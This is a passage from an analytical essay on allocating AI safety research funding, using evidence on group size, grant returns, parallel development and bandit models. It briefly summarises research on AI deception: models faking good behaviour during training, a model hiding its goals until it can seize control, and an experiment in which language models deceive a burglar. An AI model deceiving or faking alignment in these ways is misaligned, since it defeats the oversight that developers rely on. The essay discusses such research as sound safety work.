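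The bend is also uncertain in some subjects. For statistics groups, the difference between the slopes on either side of it was not statistically significant (P = 0.2), even after Kenna and Berche removed a joint submission from two universities as an outlier. Their two-line model explained 60.3 percent of the variation in quality, while a smooth quadratic curve explained 59.9 percent. In applied mathematics, the two-line model explained 74.2 percent and a logarithmic curve explained 72.8 percent. Kenna and Berche themselves say that quality does not suddenly improve at any particular group size.

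Citation counts give less support to critical mass than panel grades do. A later paper on the model, *Academic research groups* (2015), acknowledges that several citation-based analyses found no evidence that groups must pass a threshold to do acceptable work. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) cites studies of Norwegian microbiologists and British research units that found no relation between size and productivity. The same paper nevertheless reports that earlier work generally found a threshold of about five to eight people, but no conclusive evidence that larger groups gain anything more.

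To show that a group's size affects its quality, a study would need groups that grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to their quality. Kenna and Berche's data include no such changes. Their results are reasonable evidence that very small groups tend to do worse in many subjects, but not that adding three people to a particular group would improve it.

### What happens when funders concentrate grants

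Research on grant size looks at money rather than the number of colleagues. Aagaard et al. screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely, 24 of which measured how funding size relates to research performance. Nineteen looked at the size of grants. In 17 of these, larger grants were associated with worse performance or no difference, or with stagnant or diminishing returns above some threshold. The other two found a benefit but did not check whether it shrank as grants grew.

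The funding level at which returns diminished varied widely. Berg studied 2,938 grants from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences and found that output rose only modestly above roughly $250,000 to $300,000 per laboratory and fell above about $750,000. For basic research funded by the National Institute of Mental Health, diminishing returns set in at about $4.5 million per grant. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, but that critical mass may not require much money. About half of the 92 papers covered the medical sciences, and more than half concerned the United States or Canada.

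One of the largest studies in the review covers all university researchers in Quebec outside the arts and humanities. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) compared the grants of 12,720 people from 1998 to 2012 with their publications from 2000 to 2013. They assumed output grows with funding raised to a power β. A β of 1 means that doubling the money doubles the output, and a β of 0.5 gives the square-root curve.

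On the full data, β ranged from 0.08 to 0.32, depending on the field and output measure. In natural sciences and engineering, it was 0.32 for the number of articles, so doubling a researcher's funding was associated with about 25 percent more papers. In most cases, returns flattened above about CAN$50,000 a year. The 20 best-funded researchers in natural sciences and engineering received 40 times as much money as the others on average and published five times as many papers.

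However, the result depends heavily on a few people. When Mongeon and colleagues removed 60 outliers from the 3,142 researchers in natural sciences and engineering, β for articles rose from 0.32 to 0.92. For highly cited articles it reached 1.22, which means increasing returns. In the earlier example with weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the equal-marginal-returns rule would divide 100 researchers 71/20/9 if β were 0.32 and 100/0/0 if it were 0.92. The estimates may also depend on how the study treated zeros, since the method takes logarithms and about a fifth of the researchers had no funding.

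Mongeon and colleagues make no causal claim. Many of the best-funded people were deans and department heads, who may have lent their names to applications while others did the research. They also discuss whether well-funded departments attract many young scientists, whose supervision takes up senior researchers' time. That demand on their time would be a serious problem in AI safety, where senior researchers are scarce.

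The Danish centres of excellence are closer to what supporters of critical mass have in mind. Bloch and colleagues studied 57 of them, funded for up to ten years between 1993 and 2011. The centres for which they had staff data averaged 37 scientific personnel, including eight senior faculty, ten postdoctoral researchers and 15 doctoral students. The centres' papers received about twice as many citations as the average for their fields.

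Average citation impact rose with grant size up to about €1.45 million a year and then fell. The share of a centre's papers among the 10 percent most cited did not depend on grant size. Over time, impact tended to rise at the smaller centres and fall at the largest, possibly because large centres are harder to coordinate. The study had no comparison group, and the foundation had chosen researchers it considered the best in the country, so they might have done as well without the centres.

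A Japanese study by Ida and Fukuzawa has a stronger design because it compared centre members with a control group before and after the grants. Bloch and colleagues report that publications rose significantly in four of eight fields and citations in three, including information sciences. Citations fell in mathematics and physics. These results, like Kenna and Berche's figures, suggest that the benefit of a large unit depends on the subject and that theorists may gain little.

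The grant studies and the work on group size together fit a curve that rises at first and flattens early. They give a funder little reason to double a well-staffed safety group's budget in the hope of increasing returns. But the grant studies mostly compare grants to people who already have a job and a laboratory, so they are weaker evidence on whether a three-person start-up should have had ten people.

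### Small teams and new ideas

Another argument against large units is that small teams are more original. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) reached this conclusion in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* from the citation patterns of 65 million papers, patents and software projects. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), they found that teams of three or fewer more often introduce new ideas, while larger teams more often develop existing ones. Wu and colleagues recommended that science policy support teams of many sizes, because large teams often develop what small ones discover.

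They used the disruption index, which measures whether later work cites a paper without also citing the paper's own sources. Suppose 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite it together with one of its sources, and 60 cite only the sources. The index is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. A negative score means the paper mostly extends earlier work.

Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the finding is largely an artefact. Larger teams list more references, so a later paper that cites their work is more likely to cite one of those references too, which lowers the disruption score. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size. They also proposed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On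 this index, disruption also rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They show that the new index has its own bias, because a reference with less than half as many citations as the paper citing it cannot produce a negative score. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the original index classes as developing earlier work, the new one classes 106 as disruptive. They also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, those by several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be in the 5 percent that most strongly extend earlier work.

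The reply gives good reason to distrust the new index, but it doesn't explain why the original index reversed after the deletions. Large teams produce more strongly developmental papers, but that doesn't show that small teams are more disruptive overall, so the question remains open. Even if small teams are more original, the benefit may come slowly. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, argue that small teams' contributions can take a decade or more to become visible, which is a long time for anyone who expects dangerous AI systems sooner.

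The dispute matters less for agendas than it may seem, because a team here means the people who wrote one paper. An agenda with 40 researchers can consist of about 13 teams of three, so a funder can believe both that small teams have the best ideas and that an agenda needs 40 people.

### Groups, agendas and whole fields

People who warn against spreading researchers too thin may be worried about the minimum size of a research group, an agenda or a whole field. A group needs enough members to share tools, train newcomers and keep working when someone leaves. An agenda needs enough people across all groups to check one another's results and finish the work. A field needs enough people to sustain conferences, training programmes and a career path secure enough for cautious graduate students to consider.

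An agenda can have enough researchers in total but too few in each group, or the reverse. If 60 researchers are scattered across 30 universities, the total may be enough while each pair struggles alone. A single group of 12 may work very well internally on an agenda that needs 100 people before it reduces any risk.

Nearly all the evidence concerns groups and individual researchers. Kenna and Berche studied the staff that one university submitted in one subject, and Aagaard and colleagues excluded research on whole disciplines and institutions. None of this work gives a value for K in the S-shaped example, which describes an agenda. The critical mass of 25 in computer science is a figure for departments, so it doesn't show that AI safety can support only a few agendas.

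The evidence is more useful for deciding how to start work on a neglected agenda. A funder with money for six people would probably do better to hire them as one group than to give six grants to people in different cities. The case for a single group is strongest for experimental work with shared software and computing, and weakest for theory, since pure mathematicians seem to need almost no local colleagues. Someone developing a mathematical account of what an agent is may do well alone, as long as others read and criticise the work.

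Many AI safety organisations have fewer than ten staff, but some of them may reach critical mass together. In Kenna and Berche's model, research quality depends on how many colleagues a researcher can interact with, and those colleagues can work for different employers. Four organisations of five people have 40 pairs of people who talk to each other if everyone talks only to colleagues in their own organisation, and 190 if everyone talks to everyone. A shared office could connect many of the other pairs. Joint training programmes can share the work of mentoring, and open publication lets a small group use tools that others have built.

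How much this helps depends on whether people work together. Twenty researchers who share an office but work on unrelated agendas may offer one another friendship and general advice but little detailed criticism. Commercial secrecy can also prevent people working on the same problem from collaborating. None of the studies above measured the effect of shared offices or programmes on safety research, so it would be wrong to assume that small organisations are too small or that a shared office solves the problem.

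Shared offices also do little to keep a five-person organisation from collapsing if it loses its founder or its only large grant. But its researchers may find jobs with other organisations in the office, and the agenda can then continue after theirs closes.

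## Running parallel approaches to the same problem

A funder may decide which threat to focus on without knowing how to prevent it. Suppose misaligned takeover is the main danger and one reliable method of preventing it would be enough. A second success would then add little, so the funder should choose the set of approaches with the highest chance of at least one success.

### The chance of at least one success

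If each of n approaches succeeds with probability p, and they fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four independent approaches each have a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. The first approach adds 30 percentage points to that chance, the second 21, the third about 15 and the fourth about 10, so returns diminish here too.

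Now suppose all four approaches rest on one assumption, such as that future AI systems will work much like today's language models. The assumption has a 0.5 chance of being true, and all four approaches fail if it is false. Each approach still has an overall 0.3 chance of success if its chance is 0.6 when the assumption is true. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 0.49. Adding more approaches that rest on this assumption cannot raise that chance above 0.5, while two independent approaches with a 0.3 chance each reach 0.51.

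A funder can do better still by backing some approaches that work only if the assumption is true and others that work only if it is false. Suppose the funder backs two of each, and each has a 0.6 chance of success when its condition holds. Two approaches then have that chance whether the assumption is true or false.

| Four approaches, each with a 0.3 chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
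| All need the same assumption to be true | 0.49 |
| All fail independently | 0.76 |
| Two need the assumption to be true, two need it to be false | 0.84 |

Funding approaches that would fail for different reasons therefore matters more than funding many approaches. If a funder already supports the four that share an assumption, a fifth of the same kind raises the chance that at least one succeeds by less than one percentage point. An unrelated approach with only a 10 percent chance of success raises it by about five.

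These figures assume that every approach has enough people. Suppose 40 researchers would have a 0.4 chance of success on a single approach, but splitting them into four teams of ten, each on a different approach, would give each team only a 0.1 chance. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 0.34, so the funder should keep the researchers together.

### Where the assumptions of safety agendas differ

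In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that teams should work under different assumptions to make it more likely that some of them will be right. The main assumption she listed is how closely future AI systems will resemble current ones. Researchers who expect a close resemblance test current systems, while others work from first principles or look for safer designs. She thought industry researchers assumed more similarity than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work.

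Her examples of current systems were mostly reinforcement learning agents. The equivalent assumption today is that dangerous systems will come from the process that produces language models, in which developers train a network on a very large amount of text and then adjust its behaviour with feedback. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose departing from that process with Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions but not pursue goals.

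Krakovna also asked whether researchers should specify a safe objective directly or have the system learn it from data. One of her examples of the second approach was a system that learned to do a backflip from human feedback. Developers now train most language models with the same technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a later version, an AI model gives the feedback according to written principles, which is a partial return to direct specification.

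Another of her dimensions was modularity, meaning whether a system is a single unit or has separate parts that can check one another. She wanted more work on modular systems. AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite answers before a human judge, is a current example of one system checking another. Her last dimension was how abstractly to approach a problem. Someone trying to prevent harm could list specific things to protect, such as breathable air, or try to define harm in general.

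Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She defended MIRI's controversial work on this ground because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. But an approach that depends on an assumption can't raise the overall chance of success by more than the probability that the assumption is true. If that probability is 2 percent, the approach can add at most two percentage points, however neglected it is.

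Agendas with different names may also fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current training: human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In their table, the same five conditions threaten all three:

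- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training carries over badly to new situations.

A funder who backs these three techniques is therefore closer to the 0.49 case than the 0.76 one. Debate overlaps much less with representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty. Only the last condition on the list could make both fail.

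The table rests on Dung and Mai's reading of the literature, and they call their analysis exploratory. The table also conflicts with their text in places. For example, it shows no weakness to deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, but the text describes the technique as possibly prone to both. Dung and Mai also did not estimate how likely each condition is, so a funder can use the table to spot overlaps but not to calculate a portfolio's chance of success.

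### Problems with several necessary parts

Some plans fail unless every part succeeds, as in the earlier example of a safety method and a company willing to use it. A plan with four necessary parts, each with an independent 0.3 chance of success, has a less than 1 percent chance of succeeding (0.3⁴). Dropping one of four independent alternatives with the same 0.3 chance lowers the probability that at least one succeeds from 0.76 to 0.66, whereas dropping a necessary part lowers the plan's chance of success to zero.

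Many plans combine the two structures. Suppose a plan needs both a way to detect deceptive models and a way to retrain them, and a funder has four teams that each have a 0.3 chance of solving whichever part they take. If all four work on detection, the plan fails. A three-to-one split gives the plan a 0.20 chance of success (0.66 × 0.3), and two teams on each part give it a 0.26 chance (0.51 × 0.51). The funder should therefore cover every necessary part before funding a second approach to any of them.

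### When to start several paths and when to drop them

The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel development at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends it most clearly when the technical advance is large, it is very uncertain which alternative is best, early work can greatly reduce that uncertainty, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

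Nelson developed the argument in a 1961 article, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through its numerical example. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good (probability 0.4) or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, and finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one design and picks a good one if it has one.

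Nelson then added $1 million for each month that development takes. His assumptions give these averages:

| Prototypes | Cost ($ million) | Months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because it cuts the chance of being left with a poor design from 60 to 36 percent. When delay is also assigned a cost, three prototypes are best. The Air Force should drop all but one design as soon as the tests are done, because finishing even a good design costs five times as much as building a prototype. Some research agencies apply similar reasoning through staged grants.

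Scherer points out that Nelson left out trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first is poor, and a third only when the second is poor, the average cost falls to $80.4 million but development takes 65.7 months. This plan is better than all the parallel ones if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

In a separate model, Scherer considered experiments that each cost $1,000 and have a 1 percent chance of finding something worth $25,000 a year. A funder with only one year should run 108 of them, for a 66 percent chance of success. A funder with two years should plan up to 174, for an 83 percent chance, and can stop after the first year if one succeeds. A third or fourth year adds little profit. Funders therefore have reason to run approaches in parallel if they expect dangerous AI soon, but to hold some back if they have even a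 little more time.

Nelson's result depends on the test at 20 months. If that test could not distinguish good designs from poor ones, a second prototype would raise the average cost from $90 million to $100 million and save no time.

### Parallel routes in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the classic case of parallel development. Its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so delay was very dangerous. They needed a bomb design and enough fissile material, either uranium 235 or plutonium. In May 1942 they had five ways to produce the material and expected each to cost about $100 million.

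James Conant, one of the leaders, wanted to keep all five. Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that Conant thought them equally promising but expected their completion dates to differ by six months or a year. If the project dropped some early, it might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Scherer's account supports this caution. Centrifuges were among the most promising methods in December 1941, but they proved unworkable, and officials cancelled the centrifuge production plant in November 1942.

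The two materials also posed different problems, so if one failed, the other was unlikely to fail for the same reason. Scientists knew uranium 235 fairly well but found it hard to separate from ordinary uranium. Plutonium was easier to separate, but they knew almost nothing about it.

The project still nearly failed in 1944. Its preferred bomb design, the gun, fired one piece of fissile material at another. Tests showed that plutonium from a reactor would start to react too early for this design to work. The gun could still work with uranium, but none of the uranium plants had enriched the metal enough. Although the project had several routes to both a material and a design, it did not yet have a material and a design that worked together.

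Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, had kept a small group working on implosion, in which explosives compress a plutonium core. He reorganised the laboratory around that design within two weeks. The leaders also revived thermal diffusion, a uranium separation method they had passed over earlier, and used three formerly competing separation methods in sequence, each enriching the output of the one before.

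Implosion illustrates why a small team on a less favoured approach can be valuable, because its members had done two years of relevant work by the time the test succeeded in July 1945. But Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project because it is a famous success for parallel development, so this case cannot show how often the strategy fails. According to the RAND research he reviews, the benefit of extra paths falls rapidly after three or four.

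### Vaccine candidates in Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, used the same strategy against Covid-19. Developing a vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer, according to GAO, the federal audit office. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues report in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that the programme cost about $18 billion and sponsored six candidates, four of which won regulatory approval.

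The programme's leaders chose candidates partly for how differently they worked. Written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2021 lists four eligible technologies, including messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions for making a viral protein. No approved vaccine had used messenger RNA, so D'Souza and colleagues call it something of a long shot. They also note that a portfolio may do better with a candidate that is less likely to succeed on its own, if it is also less likely to fail when the others do.

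D'Souza and colleagues give 7 percent as the usual chance of success in vaccine development. If each of the six candidates had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success would have been only 35 percent, and of four or more, about 1 in 3,000. So the candidates were probably either much better than average when the government chose them or shared an advantage, such as a virus that was unusually easy to vaccinate against. A shared advantage is a source of correlation, which can make approaches succeed together as well as fail together.

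*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) models how much manufacturing capacity governments should have bought before they knew which vaccines worked. It assumes that each candidate had a fairly low chance of success and that success was only modestly correlated across candidates, so it favours buying capacity for many candidates, including some at an early stage. In the model, rich countries gained from buying a wide range, while poorer countries did best with only the candidates most likely to succeed.

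Ahuja and colleagues estimated that the world had at-risk capacity for 3.75 billion courses a year of vaccines that won approval, and that their plan would have provided 7.12 billion. With the larger capacity, the world would have finished vaccinating in October 2021 rather than June 2022 and gained another $1.14 trillion in benefits. They later acknowledged that they might have underestimated the candidates' chances of success or the correlation between them. Either error would weaken the case for funding so many candidates, but would have been hard to detect in 2020.

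### Knowing which approach has worked

Both programmes had a clear test of success. The Manhattan Project could explode a bomb in the desert, and vaccine developers could compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. D'Souza and colleagues list a well-defined technological goal among the conditions for a programme like Warp Speed. AI safety has no comparable test, because a model that hides its goals may behave well until it has a chance to take control.

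Parallel work is less useful when developers can't tell which approaches work. Suppose they can use only one of four independent approaches, each with a 0.3 chance of working. If they can identify one that works, their chance of success is 0.76. If they have to choose blindly, it is 0.3, no matter how many approaches the funder supported. A test that passes every approach that works and rejects half of those that don't would raise their chance from 0.3 to about 0.45. Better tests may therefore be worth more to a safety field than a fifth or sixth approach.

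Developers could avoid the choice by using several techniques on the same system. Dung and Mai calculate that ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. Developers also can't always combine techniques. Human feedback and representation engineering both fit current training, but it is unclear whether Scientist AI does.

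The wartime and pandemic programmes could also spend money freely to save time. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, favoured building plants for both methods when one was good and the other merely promising. A safety funder cannot do this as easily, because senior researchers may have to leave one of three existing approaches to lead a fourth.

### The case for neglected approaches

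AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment research team, bases its research programme on the case for many parallel attempts. It argues that the range of possible solutions is vast and mostly unexplored, while talent and funding go to a few popular agendas. Each neglected idea may have only a small chance of mattering, but pursuing many could make a success much more likely. The company provides researchers with engineers, management and computing power so they can quickly find out which ideas work.

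The arithmetic is sound if the ideas are independent, but at a 2 percent chance each, it takes 35 ideas to reach an even chance of at least one success. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of about 15 people work on the agenda full time, which would be less than half a person for each of the 35 ideas. The company can test ideas in turn, but it would lose some of the speed of parallel work.

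An idea may also be neglected because competent people considered it and found it unpromising. The company's ideas may also be less independent than they look, since Shallow Review describes the company's theory of change as a search for methods that improve safety and capability together. If no such method works on very capable systems, many of the ideas could fail at once. An early critic objected that the company had concentrated on alignment and paid too little attention to wider ways of reducing AI risk. The company replied that it had deliberately chosen work that suited its strengths.

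The company's best-documented result comes from self-other overlap, a training method that draws on research into empathy. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to process statements about themselves and about another person more similarly. In their main test, a burglar asks the model which room holds a valuable object that the model has been told to steal for itself. Pointing to the wrong room counts as deception.

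Training cut deceptive answers from 73.6 to 17.3 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100 to 9.4 percent in one with 27 billion, and from 100 to 2.7 percent in one with 78 billion. Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. On a general test of ability, the two larger models scored about 5 percent lower after training.

The method did not always carry over to new situations. In a treasure-hunt scenario, the two larger models stopped deceiving entirely, but the smallest still deceived in 99.7 percent of cases. The training prompts closely resembled the main test, and the models were much weaker than the best ones of 2026. The experiment also did not test a model that had developed its own reasons to deceive.

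Carauleanu and colleagues place the method within representation engineering. If Dung and Mai are right about that family of methods, this one may fail when deception emerges early in training or when good behaviour generalises poorly to new situations. A funder who already supports other work in the family would gain less protection from it than its novelty suggests. The low cost of the experiments is a better argument for funding the next stage. Training all three models, with five runs each, took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor, so it would be cheap to test whether the method still works on stronger models and less familiar forms of deception.

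## Funding research in order to learn: the bandit model

A funder can have good reason to pay for an experiment on an agenda that will probably fail, because the result will help them decide where the next grant should go. Mathematicians study such choices as bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and learns only about the option they chose. The name comes from the example of a gambler deciding which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play next when their odds are different and unknown.

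For a research funder, the arms are agendas, the pulls are grants, and the rewards are useful results. Exploitation means funding the agenda that looks best now, and exploration means funding another one to learn how good it is. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on the horizon, which is how many decisions or how much time the funder has left to use what they learn.

### A known agenda and an untried one

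Suppose a well-known agenda produces a useful result from 55 percent of its grants, and its record is so long that the funder would learn nothing from one more grant. A second agenda is untried. The funder considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely for it (a uniform prior), and therefore estimates its rate at 50 percent. After s successes in n grants, the estimate becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), so a success on the first grant raises it to 2/3 and a failure lowers it to 1/3.

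With one grant left, the funder should choose the known agenda, because its chance of success is 0.55 and the new agenda's is 0.50. With two grants left, funding the known agenda twice yields 1.10 successes on average. If the funder tries the new agenda first, the first grant yields 0.50 successes on average. If it succeeds, which happens half the time, the funder stays with the new agenda, whose expected chance of success has risen to 0.667. If it fails, the funder returns to the known agenda at 0.55. The total is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 1.108, so trying the new agenda first is slightly better.

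The advantage grows with the number of grants left. The last column below shows the success rate the known agenda would need to make the two choices equally good.

| Grants left | Known agenda only | New agenda first, then the better one | Break-even rate for the known agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.108 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 2.96 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 6.09 | 0.70 |

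With ten grants left, the funder should try the new agenda first even if the known one succeeds 69 percent of the time. This is true even for a funder with no taste for risk, because the funder can abandon a bad agenda after a grant or two and keep funding a good one to the end.

### Rules for dividing the money

Working out the best plan exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of agendas and grants grows, so researchers have developed simpler rules. In several of them, the funder calculates a number, called an index, for each agenda and gives the next grant to the agenda with the highest index.

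The Gittins index extends the last column of the table to a funder with no fixed final grant. Suppose the funder has an alternative that succeeds at a fixed, known rate. An agenda's index is the rate at which the funder would be indifferent between taking that alternative and giving the agenda at least one more grant, with the option to switch later. If each grant counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, an untried agenda with a uniform prior has an index of about 0.70. One failure lowers the index to about 0.50, so a funder with the 55 percent agenda available would give up on the new one. If each grant counts for 99 percent as much as the one before, the index starts at about 0.87 and is still about 0.70 after a failure, so the funder would persist.

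Following the Gittins index is the best policy in the standard version of the problem, where the funder makes one grant at a time, the agendas are independent, and an agenda does not change while it is unfunded.

Upper confidence bounds need less calculation. In the common version known as UCB1, the index is:

average success so far + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of grants the funder has made and n is the number that went to this agenda. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for an agenda with few grants. Suppose one agenda has succeeded in 22 of 40 grants and another in 2 of 5. Their indices are about 0.99 and 1.63, so the next grant goes to the second agenda despite its lower average. If the true success rates are 55 and 40 percent, the worse agenda receives about 34 percent of the first 100 grants, 18 percent of the first 1,000 and 5 percent of the first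 10,000. UCB1 is therefore expensive for a field that makes only a few hundred grants.

In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the funder randomly draws a success rate for each agenda from current beliefs about that agenda, then funds the agenda with the highest draw. Each agenda's chance of receiving a grant therefore equals its chance of being the best. An untried agenda with a uniform prior has a 45 percent chance of being better than the known one, so it has a 45 percent chance of getting the first grant.

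| Chance that the next grant goes to the new agenda | No results yet | After one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fund the best current estimate | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gittins index, next grant counts 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gittins index, next grant counts 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 45% | 20% | 70% |

These rules all aim for the most successes over the whole series of grants. In best-arm identification, the funder cares only about choosing well at the end of a trial period. One method is to give every agenda the same amount, drop the worse half and repeat. With eight agendas and 48 trial grants, each agenda gets two grants in the first round, the best four each get four in the second, and the best two each get eight in the third. The winner receives 14 grants in total, and the other 34 (71 percent) go to agendas that the funder rejects. This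 is sensible when trial grants are small and the later commitment is large, as with the aircraft prototypes in Nelson's example.

### The value of being able to change course

Option value is what a funder gains from being free to decide later, after learning more. In the two-grant example, a funder who had to commit both grants to the new agenda would expect 1.00 successes. A funder who starts with the new agenda but can return to the known one after a failure expects 1.108, so the option to switch is worth 0.108. Without that option, the new agenda would have fewer expected successes than the known one.

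Information has no option value if no possible result would change the next decision. Suppose the known agenda succeeds 70 percent of the time, the new one has already failed once and two grants remain. Even if the new agenda succeeded with the first of these grants, its estimated success rate would rise only to 50 percent, so the funder would still choose the known agenda for the last grant. Before paying for a pilot study, a funder can ask which result would lead them to expand the agenda and which would lead them to close it.

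The value of perfect information is the most that exploration can gain. If the funder knew the new agenda's true success rate before making any grants, they would fund whichever agenda was better and expect 0.651 successes per grant, 0.101 more than from the known agenda. Over ten grants, the limit is therefore about 1.01 extra successes. Exploring through the grants themselves gains 0.59, a little under 60 percent of that limit.

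A small grant can also keep an option open without teaching anyone much. Suppose a theoretical agenda has a 20 percent chance of becoming important within five years. If it does, an existing group would be worth 30 units, but one starting from nothing would be worth only 10. Keeping three people on the agenda is therefore worth 4 units (0.2 × 20), and the funder should do it if those people's work elsewhere would be worth less. Oppenheimer's small implosion group was valuable for this reason when the plutonium gun failed.

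### What structural biology laboratories did

There is little evidence on how research organisations handle this trade-off, because few record every option they considered. Zhuo (2025), in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, found unusually complete records in the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion programme of the US National Institutes of Health. From 2000 to 2015, its laboratories tried to determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They ran 961,260 experimental trials on 335,553 projects, each on a single protein.

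The work on protein structures fits the bandit model closely. Each protein is an arm and each trial is a pull. A trial either produces a structure or fails, and 98 percent of trials failed. Only the first success on a protein counts, since a duplicate structure adds little.

Zhuo studied the four largest laboratories, which ran 85 percent of the trials, and tried to infer the rule behind their choices from 2005 onwards. The first step was to reconstruct what each laboratory believed about every protein's chance of success on each day. The laboratories had used machine learning to predict success from a protein's properties and from past trials, so Zhuo trained similar models on the data available at the time. The second step was to compare ten decision rules by how well they predicted which trials the laboratories ran. In the rule that fitted best, the index for a protein was:

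expected reward + √(c/n) − d × (time since its last trial)

Here n is the number of trials on the protein, including the one under consideration, and Zhuo estimated c and d from each laboratory's choices. The middle term is an exploration bonus like the one in UCB1, and the last term reflects a preference for recent projects. When Zhuo tested the rule on years not used to fit it, it gave an average probability of 73 to 87 percent to trials that took place and less than 1 percent to other possible trials. The laboratories, which had no such formula, described their approach as trying many proteins once and then returning to the important or promising ones.

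The laboratories explored a great deal. An early draft of *Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022) reports that 71 percent of projects had received only one trial and fewer than 4 percent had received more than ten. A later draft describes a choice one laboratory faced on 30 May 2009 between a ninth trial on a human protein linked to disease, with a predicted success rate of 6.9 percent, and a first trial on an unfamiliar bacterial protein, with a predicted rate of 0.1 percent. It chose the bacterial protein and succeeded. One success picked with hindsight proves little, but the prediction for the unfamiliar protein was less reliable than the one for the human protein because it came from data on different proteins.

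Zhuo then simulated what would have happened under other rules. One laboratory, in California, would have gained up to 28 percent in total reward under a rule called explore-then-commit, by trying each new protein once and then always choosing the trial with the best current estimate. The other three would have gained nothing from any of the simple alternatives, because the rule that described their behaviour already did best.

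The laboratories also differed in whether exploring helped at all. A policy with no deliberate exploration would have cut the rewards of two laboratories by 65 and 71 percent, but would have raised those of the California laboratory by about 25 percent. Zhuo had data on only four laboratories, too few to explain the difference, and one laboratory's records contain many missing or misordered dates.

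The estimates also changed between drafts. The later draft of *Exploit or Explore?* estimates that the four laboratories together would have published 51 percent fewer structures without exploration, and that none of the alternative rules would have outperformed their actual choices. The 2025 version measures a weighted reward rather than a count of structures, so the figures are not directly comparable. All of them depend on a model of each protein's true chance of success, because nobody can observe the result of a trial that never took place. The study is good evidence that research organisations explore heavily, but weaker evidence on how much they should explore.

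The simulations in which laboratories had better information may matter more for AI safety. If the laboratories had known each protein's true chance of success, always choosing the best one would have roughly doubled their rewards. In most of the laboratories, this advantage was fragile. When Zhuo added large random errors to the estimates, a laboratory in Illinois did worse by always choosing the apparent best protein than it had with its usual rule. The rule with an exploration bonus still did better than the usual rule, despite the same errors. Exploration is therefore partly a protection against overconfident predictions, which are likely in a field whose experts disagree as much as those in AI safety.

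### Where safety research differs from the model

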